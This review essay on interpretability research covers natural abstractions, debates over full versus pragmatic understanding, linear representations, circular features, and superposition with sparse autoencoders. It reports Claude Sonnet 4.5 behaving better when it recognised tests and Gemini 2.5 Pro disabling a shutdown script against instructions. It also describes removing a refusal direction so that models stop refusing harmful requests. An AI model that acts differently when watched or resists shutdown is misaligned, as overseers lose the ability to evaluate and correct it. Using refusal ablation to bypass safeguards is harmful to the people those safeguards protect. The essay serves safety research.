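Olah and colleagues had only what they called anecdotal evidence for the third claim, usually known as universality. Curve detectors and detectors of boundaries between detailed and smooth areas had appeared in several image classifiers of different designs, including some trained on photographs of places instead of objects. But two features can be highly correlated and still differ, like a detector of fur texture and a detector of dogs' bodies. A proper test would identify the same features over several layers of many networks and check that similar weights connect them. Olah and colleagues thought circuits research could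 continue even if universality were false, but researchers might then have to study a few important models one at a time and hope that companies stopped replacing them every year.

Universality also does not imply that networks think as people do. Two networks could share a feature that no human can understand. We would need a separate reason to think that humans form the same concepts as networks.

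### Concepts that the world favours

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis provides such a reason. An abstraction here is a much smaller summary of something that keeps the information relevant for prediction. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a critique, describes the hypothesis as the claim that some abstractions are natural in the sense that a wide variety of cognitive systems should converge on them. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, an overview, lists as a separate claim that these are the abstractions humans use in everyday thought and language, so someone could accept convergence and still doubt that the shared abstractions are the human ones.

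Wentworth thinks the cause of convergence lies in the world. Suppose a thousand thermometers hang in a room, and each shows the temperature plus a small error. If one reading is erased and replaced with a new one that fits the other 999, the old error is lost, but the new reading still reflects the temperature because the other thermometers recorded it too. After enough replacements, all the original errors are gone, but the readings still reflect the temperature. The review *Natural Abstractions* calls the general version the Redundant Information Hypothesis, which identifies natural abstractions with information that many parts of a system share.

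A learner that sees only some parts of the world at a time has good reason to store information that helps predict the parts it hasn't seen. It has no such reason to store the errors of a single thermometer, which don't help predict anything else. This argument doesn't depend on whether the learner is a brain or a transformer, so it should apply to both.

Wentworth extends the natural abstraction hypothesis to human values. He put the chance at about 70% that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple internal representation of them. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he calls a 99% probability of doom "entirely reasonable" in worlds where natural abstraction basically fails, since an AI could not faithfully follow instructions whose meaning it had no way to represent. If the hypothesis holds, he thinks most human concepts have a faithful and reasonably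 short translation into the concepts of a strong AI.

Yudkowsky guessed that more of his disagreement with Wentworth lay in whether machine learning can reliably make an AI pursue any goal its builders choose, even if the AI has a concept of that goal. Wentworth answered that he didn't expect ordinary training to do that either.

Wentworth is also less optimistic than Olah about reading networks. He points out that a neural network is already a circuit and researchers know its inputs, so if a circuit and its inputs were enough to reveal the meaning of everything inside, interpretability would be solved. He thinks the successes came from small, simple cases such as edge detectors and the waves in clock arithmetic. He expects a network's concepts to be largely human but hard to find.

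### Objections to natural abstraction

Wentworth accepted several of the criticisms in *Natural Abstractions*. His results did not explain how a network encodes its abstractions, which is what an interpretability researcher most needs to know. His theorems also applied only to infinite systems. With only a thousand thermometers, each replacement shifts the recorded temperature slightly, until the original temperature is lost. Wentworth had expected to extend the theory to finite systems fairly easily, but later admitted it was harder than he thought.

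The reviewers also complained that, nearly two years after Wentworth announced the project, nobody had run a major experiment to test a claim he regarded as mostly empirical. He had made only fairly simple checks on small networks that recognise handwritten digits, and said he was trying to reach the right answers quickly rather than produce a defensible proof. This approach gives outsiders little reason to believe the theory, though it may be a sensible way to develop one.

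Another dispute was over how to divide the world into variables, since different divisions could yield different abstractions. Wentworth replied that physics favours local divisions, since nobody would describe five distant patches of space with one set of numbers that mixes them together. But physicists do describe a cloud of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, and the centre of mass depends on every particle.

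*Abstractions are not Natural* disputes the claim that different systems converge on the same abstractions. Its author reported in the discussion that when he said many systems don't seem to, people would agree that this was obvious but not count it against the hypothesis. If so, the hypothesis has become too vague to test, and the argument should move to narrower claims about particular systems.

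*An Ontology of Representations* argues that AI systems converge on the statistical patterns of the world at human scale, seen through human instruments and theories. Developers train them on photographs, text and code that people made, so shared data may be enough to explain shared concepts. Systems that learned from data at other scales might converge on different concepts. This objection is a problem for Wentworth, but it doesn't support item 33, since learning from human text should still yield human concepts. Wentworth's explanation and the shared-data explanation lead to different predictions for networks that learn from something else, such as raw measurements of proteins.

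One reader of *The Plan 2025 Update* (2025), a yearly account of Wentworth's research programme, thought concepts such as "love" and "humor" might be natural for humans and much less so for AIs, which resembles Yudkowsky's point about "easy to understand". Another dismissed the search for a formula for good concepts, comparing it to looking for the formula for a strong economy. The comparison is fair to the theory's present state, but it doesn't show that concepts won't converge, since strong economies resemble one another in many ways even though nobody has a formula for them.

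### Full understanding or enough to be useful

By late 2025, interpretability researchers disagreed about how much of a network they could hope to understand. Neel Nanda was the most prominent of those who had lowered their expectations. The podcast host Robert Wiblin introduced an interview with him by saying that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had was "probably dead". A few months later, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explained why Nanda's Google DeepMind team had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering.

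Nanda and colleagues listed several obstacles. Sparse autoencoders left an error in their reconstructions that showed no sign of going away. Networks compensated when researchers switched parts off, which made the experiments harder to interpret. Newer models also did much of their work over long written chains of reasoning and repeated tool use, so tracing one pass through the network explained less than before. They did not rule out that ambitious work might succeed with time, but they wanted researchers to judge it by whether it helped with an objective task, and to try the simplest methods first.

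Their model case came from Anthropic, whose Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, partly because it had become good at recognising a test and acting as ethically as possible. Researchers there derived a direction for this awareness from the model's activations on one contrasting pair of prompts. When they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Directions from sparse autoencoders, which the field had worked on for years, did no better.

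This is good evidence that the model had a usable internal counterpart to the idea of being tested. It counts slightly against Yudkowsky's expectation that an AI's concepts involving itself will match ours badly, though the model could have picked up this idea from text, since people often write about tests. The result isn't evidence that anyone understood the model. Nanda and colleagues say that the researchers' understanding was highly incomplete and that it didn't need to be complete.

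Researchers sometimes investigate a model's behaviour without examining its internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro occasionally disabled a script that was about to shut it down, even when asked to allow the shutdown. A DeepMind team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about whether to finish its maths problems or let itself be switched off. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took precedence, the model always complied.

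The pragmatists agree with Yudkowsky that nobody is close to understanding a whole network, but they think that partial understanding can already expose dangerous behaviour. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers took this approach. Hendrycks was unimpressed by the shift to pragmatism. In reply to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, he thanked Nanda for announcing it openly and called the outcome entirely foreseeable.

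Leo Gao (2025) defended the original aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving his personal opinion. He compared partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values, where each experiment yields a small and possibly misleading clue. A proper debugger, by contrast, quickly reveals assumptions the programmer didn't know they were making. He thought this kind of insight would matter most when behaviour can't distinguish between hypotheses, for instance when a model may be scheming. He also thought that people who don't know why a safety method works won't know when it is about to fail.

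On these points Gao is closer to Yudkowsky than Nanda is. He distrusts behaviour as evidence and expects many of the pragmatic methods to fail eventually. Unlike Yudkowsky, he believes complete understanding is worth a serious attempt, though he concedes that it might not be possible.

His evidence was a comparison with work from 2022, in which researchers had explained one simple behaviour of GPT-2 without trying to explain the MLPs. Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, or more than 1,500 channels in total. Gao and his colleagues had since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. They also used a slightly stricter test, replacing everything outside the circuit with its average value over all the training text.

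The comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because the OpenAI team trained new models with unusually few connections instead of explaining an existing one. Gao acknowledges this and adds that neurons picked at random from these models are much less interpretable than those in the circuits the team isolated. Every existing method scored zero on the strictest tests that he and his colleagues could devise. He sees this as an advantage because it leaves plenty of room to measure progress, and he hopes to reach a fully interpretable GPT-1, the small model that OpenAI released in 2018.

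One reader answered that "full understanding" in the strict sense is unattainable because a capable AI contains more than a human can hold in mind, which is much the same reason Hendrycks and Hiscott gave. Allowing the human to look up one question at a time doesn't help, because being certain of an answer requires ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. If Gao only wants answers that are probably right, the reader saw little reason to call his programme ambitious. The reader seems correct about certainty, but an account that covers 99% of what a model does would still be very different from a direction that happens to suppress one behaviour, even if neither is complete.

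Another reader of Gao's essay made a better argument for aiming for full understanding. Developers who correct a model using only a partial understanding of it run into Yudkowsky's problem of training against a detector. If they understand the mechanism, they can fix the fault itself and have less need to train against the warning sign.

The argument about method will probably last longer than the one about results. A critic of the DeepMind statement pointed out that Newton and Darwin could not have foreseen the uses of their theories, and feared that demanding useful results within ten years would rule out discoveries of that kind. Another participant replied that the vast majority of the world's progress is incremental. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that once researchers compete on task scores, work that improves understanding but not scores will disappear. Potts thinks AI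 researchers should be as ambitious as biologists, because people built neural networks.

Olah's auditing game could settle some of this disagreement. Nanda and colleagues already recommend a version in which some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to find it. Gao's side would have a strong case if people with a complete account of a model regularly found planted goals that others had missed using simple directions and the model's written reasoning. When Gao made his argument in December 2025, nobody had a complete account of even GPT-1.

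## Whether concepts are stored as directions

When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness from Claude Sonnet 4.5, they assumed that the model stores the idea of being tested as a direction. *Zoom In* had made a similar assumption about features in general, which researchers now call the linear representation hypothesis. If it is true, networks are less opaque than they look, because anyone who finds the right direction can read a concept out of thousands of numbers with a single dot product.

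In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Many of the papers they classified assume the hypothesis to justify a method without testing it. They also complain that researchers mean different things by the term.

### Reading, writing and adding

The hypothesis combines three claims:

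1. Reading: a weighted sum of the activations gives the strength of a concept.
2. Writing: adding a fixed vector to the activations strengthens the concept in the model's output and leaves unrelated concepts alone.
3. Adding: the activations are a sum of concept vectors, each multiplied by the strength of its concept.

Suppose a layer has only two numbers at each position and stores "French" as (1, 0) and "female" as (1, 1). A text with French at strength 3 and female at strength 2 produces 3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (1, 1) = (5, 2). The second number gives the strength of "female", and the first minus the second gives the strength of "French". If a researcher adds 4 × (1, 1) to strengthen "female", the activations become (9, 6). The reading for "female" rises from 2 to 6, and the reading for "French" stays at 3.

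The weights that read "female" are (0, 1), but the vector that writes it is (1, 1). Adding 4 × (0, 1) to (5, 2) by mistake would give (5, 6), which raises "female" to 6 but lowers "French" from 3 to −1. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, warn that reading weights and writing vectors are different mathematical objects, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. A weighted sum also may not accurately read concepts that were stored by adding vectors. When a layer holds more concepts than it has numbers, their vectors overlap and a weighted sum for one concept picks up interference from others, so *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats linear storage and linear readout as separate assumptions.

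Researchers also differ over how many concepts the hypothesis covers. The strong version is that a network represents all its features as directions, which one good counterexample would refute. The weak version is that it represents some of them that way, which almost nothing could refute. Lee and colleagues find that most papers rely on the weak version.

### From word analogies to language models

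The idea became popular through word vectors, the lists of numbers a network learns to represent words. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and his colleagues reported that, in vectors their network had learned, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" came out close to "queen". A later set of word vectors, GloVe, reached 75% accuracy on analogy tests of this kind. Its accuracy fell below 30% on a larger and more varied test from 2016, where many relations between words didn't follow the same pattern.

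Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, tested whether concepts are stored as directions in LLaMA-2 7B, a language model from Meta. They took 27 concepts, such as male to female or French to Spanish, and collected word pairs that differed only in that concept. For each pair, they subtracted the vectors that the model's final step uses to score the two words, then averaged the differences over all pairs but one. They checked whether the left-out pair's difference pointed the same way as this average, compared with the differences for 100,000 random pairs. It did for every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts.

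They also tested whether the directions could be used to detect a concept in text and to change the model's output. The French-to-Spanish direction, which was derived only from word pairs, separated Wikipedia passages in the two languages, while the male-to-female direction did not. To test changes in output, they gave the model the words "Long live the", for which the most likely next word was "king". As they added more of the gender vector, "queen" became the most likely word and "king" dropped out of the top five. The vector did not change the odds of "King" versus "king", so it altered gender but not capitalisation.

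Park and colleagues needed a way to measure angles to turn reading directions into writing vectors, but training doesn't determine one. A model's predictions depend only on the product of its final activations and the word vectors, so stretching the activations along one direction and shrinking the word vectors to match would change the angles but not the predictions. They chose a measure under which concepts that can vary independently, like gender and language, should be perpendicular, and found that most such pairs nearly were.

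The near-perpendicular pairs are weaker evidence than they seem, because random vectors with thousands of entries are also nearly perpendicular. A later paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the approach to more than 900 concepts such as "animal" and represented categories as polytopes, shapes with flat sides. A critique, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argued that these polytopes and right angles turn up practically everywhere, including where they should not. That objection doesn't apply to the "queen" result, which concerns the model's output. But the result covers only the last layer, where the model multiplies the activations by word vectors anyway. Lee and colleagues point out that experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, which this theory doesn't cover, and nobody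 has explained why it is clearest there.

### The board inside the Othello network

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board and flip the discs they trap. In 2022 Kenneth Li and his colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves without showing it a board. They then trained probes, small separate models, to predict the position of the discs from the transformer's activations. A non-linear probe could recover the board, but a probe limited to weighted sums of the activations did badly. The transformer seemed to represent the board, but not as directions.

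A year later, Neel Nanda and his colleagues trained linear probes to distinguish the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's, rather than black discs from white. Lee and colleagues report that these probes were 99% accurate at the fourth layer, while linear probes for black and white were right only 62 to 75% of the time.

Simple arithmetic explains the gap. Suppose one number is +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and another is +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Their product gives the disc's colour, with +1 for black. No weighted sum can compute a product, but a non-linear probe can, so part of the computation that recovered the colours took place in the probe. The network predicts moves for both sides in turn, and the legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player about to move. Nanda's team also changed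 the network's predicted moves by adding and subtracting vectors for the state of a square.

The network had a concept slightly different from the one researchers first looked for, and people understood it as soon as someone thought of it. The episode also shows how defenders could protect the hypothesis from any evidence, by replying to every failed linear probe that the researchers tested the wrong concept. That reply was fair in the Othello case only because someone then named the right concept and read it with 99% accuracy. In the discussion of *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, one participant notes that a vaguer definition of "feature" would rescue the hypothesis, and calls this a common move.

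### Why a readout is not enough

A successful probe doesn't show that the rest of the network uses the information it finds. The probe may have learned something that merely accompanies the concept. For example, Park and colleagues note that if the French texts are mostly about men, a probe for French could rely partly on gender. A probe with enough freedom can also solve the task itself, as happened with the Othello colours, which is one reason researchers often restrict probes to weighted sums.

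In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) grade claims about features on a six-level scale. A successful probe supports only a claim near the bottom, while claims near the top require researchers to change the feature and measure the effect on the network's behaviour. Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish how a representation forms from whether the network uses it.

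In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark studied how language models represent truth. They collected simple statements that were clearly true or false and found that, in large enough models, a direction separated the two groups. Probes trained on one set of statements also worked on sets about other subjects. When they shifted a model's activations along such a direction while it was running, the model treated false statements as true and true ones as false. This intervention is much better evidence than the probe results alone. But simple statements can't show whether the direction represents truth or something close to it, such as what most writers would assert.

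In 2024 Andy Arditi and his colleagues used a similar method to find a single direction for refusal, the tendency of a chat model to decline harmful requests. For each of 13 open models, they averaged the activations on harmful requests and subtracted the average on harmless ones. When they removed the resulting direction from the residual stream, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests, although their developers had trained them to refuse. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests as well.

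Yao and colleagues dispute that these two experiments concern the same thing. Adding a vector moves the activations by a set amount, so the vector's length and sign both matter. Removing a direction sets the activations' component along that line to zero, whatever the vector's length or sign. Both operations are legitimate, but they support somewhat different claims. The direction could also be a switch that the model sets after it classifies a request, in which case the experiments don't explain how it classifies requests.

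According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a concept's direction can change from one layer or language to another, and the effect of a steering vector may level off as the vector gets longer. Steering with a single vector also often makes a model's writing less fluent or changes behaviour that researchers did not intend to change.

### Days on a circle, characters on a curve

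The best-known exceptions to the idea that each concept is stored as a single direction are cyclic concepts. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to search GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped the autoencoders' dictionary entries that pointed in similar directions and looked at the shape each group formed. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle.

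Placing the days of the week on a circle takes two numbers per day. If Monday is day 0, then day d sits at (cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7)). Counting forward moves around the circle, and Sunday is next to Monday, which would be impossible if the days were in order on a straight line. Neither number means much alone. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude would not meet this definition, because they could be two separate features that describe the same place.

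The team then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday problems and 143 of 144 month problems correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 even though it has the circles too, so finding a representation doesn't show that a model can do anything useful with it.

In the two more capable models, Engels and colleagues moved the starting day or month to another point on its circle and replaced the rest of the activations at that word with their average. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as copying in the entire layer's activations from a prompt about the other day or month. When they set Mistral's activations to arbitrary points in the plane of the weekday circle, the answers indicated that the angle encoded the day.

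Quantities that never repeat can also lie on curves. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of a fixed width. To decide whether the next word fits, the model needs to track how many characters are already on the line, although its input consists of tokens. The researchers found that the model represents this count along a curved path in a few dimensions. Families of features each cover a stretch of the path, much as place cells in an animal's brain respond to particular locations. Attention heads then twist the curve to estimate the room left on the line, and in the resulting arrangement a straight boundary separates cases where the line should break from cases where it should continue. Outsiders can't inspect Claude's activations, so Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *chasing the counting manifold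 in open llms*, looked for the same structure in open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and published their code.

Curves matter in practice because steering usually follows a straight line. If the days of the week formed a perfect circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Tuesday to Friday would be only 0.22 of the radius from the centre, far from any day. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tried both routes in Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for each answer, then moved the activations in 50 steps either along the curve or straight across. Along the curve, the most likely answer moved through the neighbouring days in order, whereas on the straight route, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. Across the four tasks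 they tested, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any of the expected answers near the midpoint of the straight route.

They also measured how different the model's output probabilities were for each pair of answers, and compared this with the distance between the corresponding activations:

| Task | Correlation, distance along the curve | Correlation, straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
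| Days of the week | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Distance along the curve is the better guide in every task, and for ages straight-line distance is a poor one. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar failure of straight lines for a model's estimate of a number. Steering in a straight line from an estimate centred on 300 towards one centred on 700 made the estimate far too spread out at 500, while following the curve kept the spread roughly constant. Both studies used quantities whose order the researchers already knew, so the results are good evidence that curves affect behaviour but poor evidence of how many concepts have them.

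### Refuted or widened?

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah replied to the work on circles. He admitted that his team's 2022 definition had mixed up two ideas, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly. He thought the second mattered much more. By linear behaviour he meant that features combine by addition and that scaling a feature's vector changes its intensity but not its meaning.

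A circle can meet both conditions. Each day of the week is a ray from the centre, distance along the ray is intensity, and changing the day means moving to another ray. Engels and colleagues found roughly this in GPT-2, where a further direction set the radius, so the shape resembled a cone. Probes also still work, since a weighted sum along Tuesday's ray of a perfect circle gives 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, and a negative number for each of the other four days. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in Olah's sense, and non-linear only in that no single direction contains them.

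The circles show that not every concept is a single direction. The hypothesis can be widened to include them and still be meaningful, as long as the wider claim could be proved false, and it has failed at least once. In 2024 Róbert Csordás and his colleagues found that recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one token at a time, could store a token's position by the size of a vector, with the positions forming layers like an onion's. Scaling such a vector changes which position it stands for, which breaks Olah's condition and is a clear counterexample to the strong version of the hypothesis, though not in a transformer. The exceptions that Lee and colleagues list for transformers mostly depart less from the hypothesis, such as spirals for the numbers in two-digit sums and for the periodic table.

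Facts are a less regular exception. For some relations, multiplying the activations for a subject by a single matrix and adding a constant gives the activations for the right answer. This works for countries and their capitals but not for companies and their chief executives, although models have learned both. Jack Merullo and his colleagues found in 2025 that such a rule tends to appear when the subject and answer often occur together in the training data. If that is the cause, common knowledge will be easier to read than rare knowledge. That would make these tools less useful for finding unusual cases, which fits Hendrycks and Hiscott's worry about exceptions.

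Lee and colleagues want each claim to specify in advance the model, the place in it, the concept, the set of inputs, and whether the claim is about reading the concept or about the model's use of it. Researchers could settle much of the dispute by applying that rule to a few hundred concepts, not chosen for being easy, in a single large transformer. For each concept, they would compare the best weighted sum with a non-linear probe, then change the concept and observe the output. They would also need to change two concepts at once and check that each has the same effect as it does alone, because most experiments so far change one concept at a time and so test addition only weakly. The wider hypothesis would be doubtful if many concepts that the model demonstrably uses failed to combine by addition or changed meaning when scaled.

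## Superposition, and the dictionaries built to undo it

If a network stores concepts as directions, researchers still have to find them, and there may be a great many. A layer with 1,000 numbers has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but a language model has information about far more than 1,000 things. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks fit in the extra features by letting directions overlap, which works because most features are absent most of the time. If that is right, the neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars is shared by two clear concepts. The network is then hard to read, even though its concepts are ones humans can understand.

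### A network whose features are known in advance

Researchers have no complete list of the features in a real language model, so they cannot compare the number of features with the number of dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training tiny networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen.

The input is a list x of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. In a language model, a comparable feature might be a mention of Martin Luther King, which almost every token lacks. The network has to compress x into a shorter list h of m numbers and then rebuild the original:

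h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i. Multiplying h by Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns swapped, reads each feature back with a weighted sum along its own direction. The list b holds one adjustable constant per feature, its bias, and the ReLU function turns negative results into zero. Training lowers this loss:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

It adds up the squared errors over all inputs and features, and weights each feature by its importance, Iᵢ.

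Elhage and colleagues also trained a version without the ReLU. It always kept the m most important features, gave each one its own dimension and ignored the rest. An approximate formula for its loss explains why:

L ∼ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

The length of a feature's direction, ‖Wᵢ‖, is 0 if the network does not represent the feature and 1 if it fully represents it, so the first sum shrinks as the network represents more features. The second sum is interference. Wⱼ · Wᵢ measures how much two directions overlap, and so how strongly feature i shows up in the reading for feature j. In this version, storing more features than there are dimensions never lowers the loss, because the interference adds at least as much loss as the extra features remove.

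The ReLU changes the second sum. If only one feature is active, and at full strength, the loss becomes:

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

The ReLU erases negative overlap, and a slightly negative bias erases small positive overlaps as well. Most of the remaining error occurs when several features are active at once, which is rare if the features are sparse.

A network can store two features in one dimension, the first as +1 and the second as −1, but it can't recover both when they are active together. If only the first is active, at 0.8, then h is 0.8 and the two readings are 0.8 and −0.8. The ReLU turns these into 0.8 and 0, which are correct. If the second is also active, at 0.5, then h is 0.3, and the network outputs 0.3 for the first feature and 0 for the second.

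Suppose a network has one dimension for two equally important features, each active with probability p. With biases of zero, the average loss from sharing the dimension is p²/3. A network that stores one feature perfectly and always guesses the average for the other has a loss of p/3 − p²/4. Sharing is better whenever p is below 4/7, and at p = 1% the loss from sharing is about 100 times smaller. Shi and colleagues note that a purely linear readout can't achieve this reduction, because it leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained no matter how rare the features are.

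Elhage and colleagues trained networks on this case, varying the sparsity and the importance of the second feature. Depending on these settings, the networks left that feature out, stored it opposite the first, or used the whole dimension for it. The shifts between these outcomes were sharp, like the change from ice to water.

### Five features in two dimensions

The team also gave a network five features of differing importance and two dimensions to store them in. When every feature was always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

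In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart and the others are 144° apart. Neighbours overlap by cos 72° = 0.31 and non-neighbours by cos 144° = −0.81. If the directions have length 1 and the biases are zero, the readings before the ReLU are as follows:

| Active at full strength | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
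| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When feature 1 is active alone, the ReLU removes the two negative readings but leaves some interference in the neighbours. When two neighbours are active, the network recovers the right features but overestimates their values. The error is much worse when features 1 and 3 are active together, because their sum points exactly along feature 2, which is absent. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular account of this research, gives the example of a network in which activating "dog" and "heart" together might register as "apple".

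How much this matters depends on how often features are active together. If each feature is independently active 1% of the time, then when one is active, the chance that at least one of the other four is active too is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4%. The chance of a harmful collision, with a non-neighbour, is about 2%. In return, the network represents five features instead of two.

The network can also remove the leftover 0.31 by stretching the directions to a length of 1.2 and setting every bias to −0.45. The output for feature 1 is still 1, and the outputs for its neighbours are zero. But a feature at strength 0.5 now gives an output of only 0.28, so this reduces noise but underestimates weak features. The trained networks settled on a slightly negative bias.

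Elhage and colleagues also found features arranged in triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons in a larger version with 400 features and 30 dimensions. They thought this looked "too elegant to be true" and was probably at least partly peculiar to the toy model. Real networks are more likely to share a general property of high-dimensional spaces, which is that the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A layer thousands of numbers wide therefore has room for far more features than its width suggests.

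A real network also has to compute with its features. In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. One feature normally takes two neurons, one for positive inputs and one for negative ones, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features exactly. When the features were sparse enough, the network handled more features than it had neurons, with some errors. Elhage and colleagues therefore suggest that a real network may be a noisy simulation of a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron. But Shi and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Adler and Shavit that, for certain families of tasks, computing the results takes more width than storing them.

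### Mixed neurons without superposition, and the reverse

Researchers have observed polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things. Superposition is one possible explanation, but a neuron can be polysemantic for other reasons, even though people often use the two terms interchangeably.

Smolensky's patterns for "dog" and "asleep" are the simplest case. Each concept is spread over both units, so each unit looks mixed. Because there are only two features in two dimensions, and they are at right angles, rotating the axes by 45° gives a separate number for each concept.

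*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a neuron that responds to several features and that no change of axes can fix. A network has a single neuron that can only be on or off. Each input contains one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, each of which determines a different next token. If the neuron switches on only for A, the network predicts perfectly in a quarter of cases and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron switches on for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron, even though there is no superposition.

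This is why the team's first plan, to train language models without superposition, failed. Even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, which makes overlap impossible, the neurons were still hard to interpret.

Superposition can also occur in a transformer's residual stream, which has no neurons but can hold more features than it has dimensions. Rotating the stream and applying the opposite rotation in every part that reads from it would leave the model's predictions unchanged. No single coordinate of the stream has a special role, so it makes no sense to ask whether one of them is polysemantic.

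A neuron may also seem to respond to unrelated things because the observer lacks the concept that connects them. Someone who had never heard of mammals might see a neuron respond to bats, whales and mice, and conclude that it was polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues preferred to define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they admitted that this definition was slightly circular. They avoided defining features as properties that humans understand because AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-folding system, might use a chemical structure that no one yet recognises.

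### Why this makes a network hard to read

If superposition is widespread, inspecting one neuron at a time reveals little, because each neuron contributes to many features and each feature is spread over many neurons. Inspecting single neurons can also mislead. In the absolute-value experiment, many neurons had a large weight for one main feature and smaller weights for others. All or nearly all of their strongest activations came from the main feature, so someone who looked only at those activations would have thought each neuron represented a single feature.

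Superposition also makes it hard to confirm that a list of a model's features is complete. Elhage and colleagues wanted a complete list because it would let researchers make claims such as "no feature for deception takes part in this circuit". Without superposition, researchers could find one interpretable direction, remove it and look for the next, until nothing was left. This fails under superposition because the directions overlap, so removing one also removes part of the others.

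The team saw two basic ways to deal with superposition, which researchers could also combine. One was to train networks without it, an approach Bricken and colleagues later abandoned. The other was to accept superposition in an ordinary network and find the feature directions afterwards.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

To recover the directions, researchers have to split a short list of activations into contributions from a much longer list of features. This generally has no unique answer, just as many different sets of numbers add up to 10. The problem can be solved if only a few features are active at a time.

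A sparse autoencoder learns such a decomposition. It takes an activation list x from the network under study and works out a strength fᵢ for each entry in its dictionary:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a learned list of weights and cᵢ a learned constant. It then rebuilds the activations as a sum of the dictionary's directions dᵢ, plus a constant list b:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Bricken and colleagues, and later Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained autoencoders of this kind at Anthropic. The 2024 version of the loss has two terms:

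‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalises the difference between the real and rebuilt activations. The second penalises the total strength of all active entries, which pushes most strengths to zero, and λ sets how much this counts. Multiplying each fᵢ by the length ‖dᵢ‖ stops the autoencoder from lowering the penalty by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to match.

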